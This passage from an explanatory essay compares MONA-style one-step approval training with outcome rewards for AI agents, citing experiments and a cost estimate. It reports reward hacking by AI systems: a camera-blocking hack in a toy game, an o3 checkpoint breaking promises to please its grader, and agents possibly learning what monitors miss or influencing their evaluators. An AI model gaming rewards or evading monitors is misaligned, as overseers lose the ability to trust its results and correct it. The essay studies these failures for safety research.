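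Byrnes expected that rewarding short-horizon approval would greatly reduce what highly capable AI could do, perhaps so much that it could do nothing significant. For the systems that existed when he wrote, he thought it might not reduce capability at all, and might even increase it, because they weren't good at working things out for themselves. He also worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found.

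### Heath's experiment with learned approval

Exact approval is available only in toy problems, so Heath tested an imperfect evaluator in its place in the camera game. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of moves. One estimates the probability that a move leads to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it leads to hacking. The approval score is the first estimate minus the second.

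Heath varied the number of examples, the horizon and the length of training, and in some runs he adjusted the classifiers' probabilities to make them more accurate. None of the runs with learned approval returned to the heavy hacking of ordinary RL. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

The two figures come from training runs of very different lengths. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, each of which is a single move in the game, and none of his runs lasted more than 3,072. The original agents trained for about a million. Since a game can last 50 moves, Heath's best agent had the equivalent of about 31 full-length games in which to learn. His comparison therefore changes two things at once:

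| Intended behaviour | 1,536 moves of training | About a million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact approval | Not in the comparison | 99.9% |
| Learned approval | 11.9% | Not in the comparison |

Two missing figures are needed to tell how much of the gap comes from imperfect approval and how much from undertraining. The first is for exact approval after the same short training, which would show how much any agent can learn in that time. If it were also around 12%, the classifiers would explain none of the gap. The second is for learned approval after longer training, which would show whether the agent eventually catches up.

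The absence of hacking is just as hard to interpret. Hacking here means blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, which is more complicated than pushing in one, and this agent rarely managed even that. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training could bring either competence or hacking. He also warns that his classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and notes that he ran most settings only once.

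Heath nevertheless concludes that the main problem is now to build approval models with enough foresight to train a capable agent. That may well be right, but his pilot is very weak evidence for it. The pilot is mainly useful because others can easily rerun it: he has published the code and settings, and a million moves on a four-by-four grid takes little computation.

### How agents learn now

Most published training for language models rewards outcomes. According to Yang and colleagues, the reward is typically zero until the end of a response, when the model gets a score for something such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

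The same is increasingly true of agents that operate phones and computers. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a web agent that learns from entire sequences of actions so that it can learn "delayed gratification". *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) describes an agent that was first trained on single steps to build basic skills and then rewarded for whole tasks. The paper describes scoring each step accurately in complex tasks as nearly impossible.

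These publications are only a partial guide to the leading companies' models. For *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, and they note that unpublished industrial work is under-represented. The o3 checkpoints described earlier learned mainly from checked results, which is consistent with the pattern.

Outcome rewards have a serious weakness on long tasks because an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. An agent that gets each stage right half the time will complete ten stages about once in 1,000 attempts, and twenty stages about once in a million. In a simulated task in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a single success took more than 12 million attempts. Chen and colleagues find that researchers are responding by adding scores for individual steps.

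Earlier work compared the two kinds of feedback on maths problems. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of correct answers, though step feedback produced sounder reasoning. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues got better results with step feedback on harder problems, using a large collection of human judgements of individual steps.

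Recent methods for agents mostly combine the two:

| Method | Where the step scores come from |
|---|---|
| *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) | A judge that sees what happened immediately after the step |
| *ProCredit* (2026) | Checks of how much closer the step brought the task to completion |
| *AttnSR* (2026) | How much the model's final response drew on the step, with the final result deciding whether that counts for or against it |

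*OpenClaw-RL* adds the average step score to the reward for the final outcome. It reports that the step scores help on long tasks, and cites earlier work in which the same combination consistently beat outcome rewards alone. With *AttnSR*, agents did better on simulated science tasks at every training stage checked, while needing 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. The benefit depended on which steps got the credit, and simply adding more step rewards did not produce it.

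This is good evidence that detailed feedback can improve performance, but weak evidence about how much MONA reduces capability. All three methods base their step scores partly on results, whereas MONA replaces outcomes with an evaluator's forecast.

Researchers have also saved labour by having a model finish a problem many times from a given reasoning step and counting how often it succeeds, instead of asking people to judge the step. Yang and colleagues report that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. Farquhar and colleagues do not allow them in MONA because they depend on outcomes.

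Evidence on whether AI evaluators can judge steps well is mixed. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent, found it unreliable to have a model judge a long task as a whole. The developers instead split each task into parts, such as opening a shop's app and then searching for an item, and had the model check each part. Its verdicts matched human spot checks 94% of the time over 320 recorded tasks, which supports the idea that smaller units are easier to judge. But the model could see whether each part had succeeded, and the developers used its verdicts to choose examples for the agent to imitate, not as rewards.

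### Phone agents trained with and without later rewards

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, come closer to measuring what a short horizon costs. They trained versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on the same recordings of experts using phones. The model earned most of its reward for choosing the same action as the expert. One version learned from each action's own reward, while another also got credit for later rewards. The researchers then tested both on tasks that the agents had to complete by themselves:

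| Tasks completed | Before training | One-step rewards | Later rewards included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | 14.9% | 15.7% | 30.4% |
| AITW-Gen (300 tasks) | 50.5% | 54.6% | 70.2% |
| AITW-Web (150 tasks) | 28.8% | 19.8% | 36.3% |

The one-step version hardly improved on AndroidWorld and got worse on the web tasks. If the horizon were the only cause, shortening it would mean a very large loss of capability.

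However, the two versions also differed in what they saw during training. The one-step version always continued from the expert's previous actions, never from its own. The other version continued from its own earlier actions and reasoning, with corrections where it departed from the expert. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results of one-step training partly to this mismatch. A MONA agent doesn't have this problem, because it trains on episodes it played itself.

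The rewards also differed from approval. An evaluator can give a high score to a good action that the expert didn't choose, and can consider where that action leads. The experiment is therefore a warning about one-step imitation of experts, and MONA could lose much less capability on the same tasks. Measuring that loss would require a third version that acts on its own history and learns from an evaluator's forecast at each step.

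### When the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify it. They recommended that developers first improve monitoring and fix hacks as they find them. They expect this approach to stop working when agents become capable enough to hide their hacks, or to do serious harm before developers can fix the hacks.

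Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. For these, they say developers who don't fully trust their monitor shouldn't use its verdicts as a reward in ordinary RL, because the failures that survive training are the ones the monitor misses. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

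Suppose ordinary RL produces a supplier assistant that succeeds in 80% of projects, and MONA produces one that succeeds in 70%. If each success is worth $100,000, MONA's lower success rate costs an average of $10,000 per project. If the evaluator's extra work adds $3,000, the total is $13,000. If an undetected multi-step hack would cost $2 million, MONA is worth using when it prevents such a hack in more than 0.65% of projects, or about one in 150.

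This calculation excludes the drop in measured reward, hacks that a monitor would have caught in time, and hacks that fit within one step, which MONA does not prevent. The rate of undetected hacks is the hardest number to find because, by definition, nobody has counted them.

Reward hacking has become harder to dismiss since early 2025, when Shah said there wasn't much serious hacking going on. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually broke its promise when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. Outcome checks have also proved less reliable than they looked. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing real software problems, came from weak tests or leaked answers.

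The advice to try monitoring first still holds. GPT-4o's flattery occurred within single replies, so one-step training on the same users' ratings would not have prevented it. Researchers were able to measure the broken promises in the o3 study, and the results don't show that the model used early steps to set up later rewards. The case for MONA would be much stronger if developers found multi-step hacks that their monitors had missed for months.

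The o3 results strengthen the exception for monitors. If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, a model that adapts to whatever it believes its grader wants seems more likely to learn what the monitor can't see.

Developers could also apply one-step training to only part of an agent's work. They might withhold later rewards from steps that affect how the agent is judged, such as writing its own tests or summarising a file for a monitor, and train the other steps on outcomes as usual. The agent could then still discover surprising strategies in the rest of its work, but it might also discover a way to influence its evaluator through a step the developers thought was harmless.
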